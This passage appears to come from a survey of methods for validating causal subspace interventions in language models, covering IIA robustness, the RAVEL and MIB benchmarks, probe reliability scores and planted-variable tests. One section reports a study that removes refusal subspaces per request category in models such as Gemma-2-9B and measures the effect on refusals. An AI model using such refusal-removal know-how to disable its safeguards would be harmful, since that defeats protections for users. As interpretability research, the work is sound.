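In one test, one of 20 irrelevant passages written by GPT-4 came before the instruction. The highest IIA fell from 0.86 to 0.83, while Alpaca's own accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.84. In the other, Alpaca had to answer "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no", and the highest IIA was again 0.83.

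These figures are the best over all layers and positions, so they could stay high even if a subspace stopped working in one place, as long as another worked elsewhere. To check for this, Wu and colleagues compared the scores across layers and positions before and after each change. The correlation was 0.99 for the irrelevant passages and 0.87 for the new answer words. Most of the IIA lost with the new words was at the last token in the top layers, where the subspace probably represented the word "yes" rather than the result of the comparison, two possibilities that can't be told apart using only yes/no prompts.

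The result of a check also depends on how the test data differ from the training data. *RAVEL*, a benchmark about the attributes of cities, people, objects, verbs and occupations, has one test with new entities and another with new prompt templates. In the early layers of Llama2-7B, subspaces for a city's country failed on new cities. A test with only new prompt templates could have missed this failure, because the same cities would have appeared in training.

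### Whether other concepts change

Even a subspace that transfers well may carry more than the intended concept. *RAVEL* tests for this with two scores. Suppose the subspace should hold a city's continent, and the swap copies its value from Tokyo to Paris. The model should then answer "Asia" for the continent of Paris but still answer "French" for its language. The cause score is the share of continent prompts on which the model gives the source city's continent. The isolate score is the share of prompts about another attribute on which the answer stays the same, averaged over all the other attributes. The final score is the average of the two.

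| Method | New entities | New templates |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the whole activation | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Principal components | 39.5% | 39.1% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| RLACE-style probe | 48.8% | 50.9% |
| DAS | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1% | 65.6% |

Multi-task DAS adds the isolate score to the training objective, which explains some of its lead. The table lacks a needed baseline, an intervention that does nothing. Such an intervention would have a cause score near zero and an isolate score near 100%, since the benchmark keeps mainly prompts that the model answers correctly. The average of the two would be about 50%, higher than the sparse autoencoder's average in either test.

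Larger subspaces generally had higher cause scores and lower isolate scores, as one would expect if the extra dimensions carry other attributes. Multi-task DAS did well with 4% of the activation's dimensions, or about 160. The smallest subspaces tested had about 1%, or roughly 40, so these results don't show whether any attribute fits in one or two dimensions.

No method could change a city's country without also affecting its language, or its latitude without its longitude, although language and continent could be separated. Shared dimensions could explain these failures, but they are not the only possible cause. If later layers infer the language from the country, changing a subspace that holds only the country would still change the language. A side effect on another concept is therefore stronger evidence against a subspace when that concept does not depend on the one being changed.

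Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, look for side effects in the activations instead of the answers. They use BERT and sentences such as "the boy with the keys … the door", where the verb should agree with "boy", not "keys". After intervening on the subject's grammatical number, they use separate validation probes to read the number of both nouns from the edited activation.

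Completeness measures how close the output of the probe for the subject is to the intended result. If the intervention should make the subject plural and the probe gives "plural" a probability of 0.95, completeness is 0.95. Selectivity measures how little the output of the probe for the other noun changes, relative to the largest possible change. If its probabilities go from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4, each changes by 0.3 out of a possible 0.9, so selectivity is 1 − 0.3/0.9, or 0.67. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two, here 0.78. Unlike *RAVEL*'s average, the harmonic mean is near zero for an intervention that does nothing.

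| Method, at BERT's last layer | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep (moves activations across linear probes' boundaries) | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM (moves activations to fool a nonlinear probe) | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP (erases) | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE (erases) | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

AlterRep and INLP use the same linear probes, but AlterRep's reliability is 0.83 and INLP's is 0.46. So these scores depend on the operation applied to a subspace as well as on the subspace itself. The rank that gave the best reliability also varied, from 8 for INLP to 33 for RLACE, although the concept has only two values.

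Erasure can have low completeness even when it has removed the concept. After a perfect erasure, the probe should assign a probability of 0.5 to each value. If it instead assigned 0.99 to "singular" for every erased activation, its output would carry no information about the subject, but completeness would be only 0.02. Canby and colleagues suspect that something similar happens, because the probes were not trained on erased activations.

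The nonlinear methods were more reliable than AlterRep in layers 1 to 9 but less reliable in the last three. A linear subspace that works well near the output is therefore weak evidence that one will work well in earlier layers. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies the same measures to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M, using tasks that include those of Arora and colleagues.

In Sharma and colleagues' study of refusal, removing the subspace for one category of request affected refusals in other categories about as much as refusals in that category. The log-odds of refusal changed by 3.0 to 4.7 on average in other categories, compared with 3.1 to 5.0 in the category itself. The side effects were also asymmetric. In Gemma-2-9B, removing the subspace for deceptive requests greatly affected refusals of sexual and harmful requests, but removing the subspace for either of those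 had little effect on refusals of deceptive requests.

Removing one category's subspace can affect a second category more than the reverse, even though the overlap between the two subspaces is the same both ways. Suppose that the log-odds of refusing equal the first coordinate and that every request lies at (1, 0). If category A has the direction (1, 0) and category B has (0.6, 0.8), removing A's direction lowers the log-odds by 1 for B's requests, while removing B's direction lowers them by only 0.36 for A's. Sharma and colleagues give a similar explanation. Strong side effects occurred mainly when two subspaces overlapped and the removed one lay close to the directions that separate refusing from complying, though this pattern was weaker in the Mistral models.

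These side effects may be weak evidence about whether refusal has a low rank, because all five categories end in the same choice between refusing and complying. If a model makes this choice along one direction, removing that direction should affect every category. Sharma and colleagues also applied the method to sycophancy, with a separate dataset. An intervention on refusal that changed sycophancy, or the reverse, would be a clearer failure of selectivity, since the two behaviours have different outputs.

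They also varied the rank in one layer of Gemma-2-9B.

| Rank removed | Effect on own category | Effect on other categories | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 3.8 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 5.1 | 0.82 |

Sharma and colleagues conclude that one dimension is not enough, but the table shows only that the first direction they found is not enough. Their method subtracts the average difference between complying and refusing before it looks for directions, so the rank-1 subspace may not contain the difference of means, the direction used in earlier work on refusal. A better single direction might be enough. As in *RAVEL*, the extra dimensions also brought more side effects.

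These tests cover only the concepts that someone thought to measure. For a broader check, Bhalla and colleagues steered four models towards various topics on 210 open-ended prompts and had a language model rate whether the text was still grammatical, consistent and relevant to the prompt. Interventions often made the text less coherent, and asking for the topic in the prompt worked better. If a vector raises the number of positive words but also ruins the sentences, its effect may come from general disruption.

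### Networks with known answers

All the checks so far apply to models whose real variables nobody knows. So does most of *MIB*, which compares methods for locating a hypothesised variable. On multiple-choice science questions, the hypothesis is that the model first stores the position of the right answer and then looks up its letter. Suppose the right answer is D in the base question, and in the source question it is the second option, labelled Q. The swap should produce B, the letter of the second option in the base question, if the subspace holds the position, and Q if it holds the letter.

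For addition, the hypothesis is that the model carries a one. If the base is 17 + 25 and the source is 30 + 47, replacing the base's carry with the source's should change the answer from 42 to 32. The table gives the IIA in percent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

| Method | Position, Gemma-2 2B | Position, Llama-3.1 8B | Carry, Gemma-2 2B | Carry, Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
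| DAS | 76 (88) | 74 (84) | 31 (35) | 54 (65) |
| Selected neurons | 63 (80) | 69 (82) | 33 (43) | 47 (58) |
| Selected principal components | 64 (81) | 72 (83) | 32 (44) | 37 (56) |
| Selected autoencoder features | 54 (70) | 55 (67) | 32 (44) | 38 (55) |

DAS was the best method overall, and sparse autoencoder features were no better than individual neurons. The low scores for the carry could mean that Gemma doesn't compute a carry at all, or that every method missed the variable. Because the correct answer isn't known, the benchmark can rank methods but can't show which explanation is right.

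Later methods have improved on these scores. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that one team made significant gains with low-dimensional and nonlinear projections. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) describes activations by their local geometry, and its method is often competitive with supervised ones. Higher scores from nonlinear maps should be interpreted carefully, because Sutter and colleagues found that such maps can reach perfect IIA on untrained networks. The hidden test set guards against memorised examples, but running each new method on an untrained model would show more directly whether it can score well without a trained model.

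*MIB* does include one test with a known answer, in the part of the benchmark about circuits, the sets of connections between components that carry out a task. The researchers trained a model to complete sentences about two people using a circuit they had specified. They scored each method on how well it ranked the true connections above the others, where 0.5 is chance. The best method scored 0.81. Testing each connection separately by swapping in its value from another input scored only 0.28. In GPT-2, the same method found the circuits that best matched the full model's behaviour, so doing well on that measure in one model does not guarantee that a method will find a known mechanism in another. The researchers suggest that the low score arose because the method used too few examples, and that the effect of one connection may not predict the effect of many together.

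Tests with planted variables are rarer for subspaces. Examples are the two-unit network in which a 20-degree rotation separates the inputs, Sutter and colleagues' networks with known formulas, and Jin and colleagues' simulation of a two-dimensional concept.

A similar test could show whether a rank found by DAS can be trusted. Researchers could train a network the same size as the one being studied to store a yes/no variable along a single direction, then run the search with the same settings and number of examples. If Boundless DAS returned 200 dimensions for that variable, the 200 dimensions it found in Alpaca would be little evidence of how many Alpaca uses.

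### Testing a claim about sentiment

Suppose a researcher trains one-dimensional DAS on short film reviews and claims that "this rank-1 subspace carries sentiment". The table lists results that would count against the claim.

| Other explanation | Test | Result that would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Many directions would do | Swap along other directions in which the activations vary equally | These swaps flip nearly as many answers |
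| The search created the effect | Train DAS with "dog" and "give" as the answers, and on an untrained copy of the model | The effect is about as large with "dog" and "give", or DAS works on the untrained copy and on new reviews |
| The direction fits the training prompts | Use real reviews, new adjectives and new answer words | The swap does little better than leaving the activation alone |
| The direction carries another concept | Use reviews such as "not bad at all", where the opinion and the tone of the words differ | The effect follows the words and not the opinion |
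| The edit changes much else | Ask about the film's genre or the number of actors | These answers change as often as the sentiment does |
| The edit opens a dormant pathway | Copy the whole activation from the other review | The full copy has no effect, although the swap does |
| Sentiment needs more dimensions | Train DAS at ranks 2 and 3 and test on new reviews | A higher rank flips clearly more answers |
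| The search can't measure rank | Plant a two-dimensional concept in a similar network | DAS scores equally well at rank 1 |

If rank 2 worked better on new reviews, the direction might still carry sentiment, but the claim that the subspace is rank-1 would be wrong. If the effect followed the tone of the words, the rank might still be right, but "sentiment" might be the wrong name. The DAS direction that Tigges and colleagues found worked much worse on real reviews than on templates, so the evidence for it is weaker on ordinary text.
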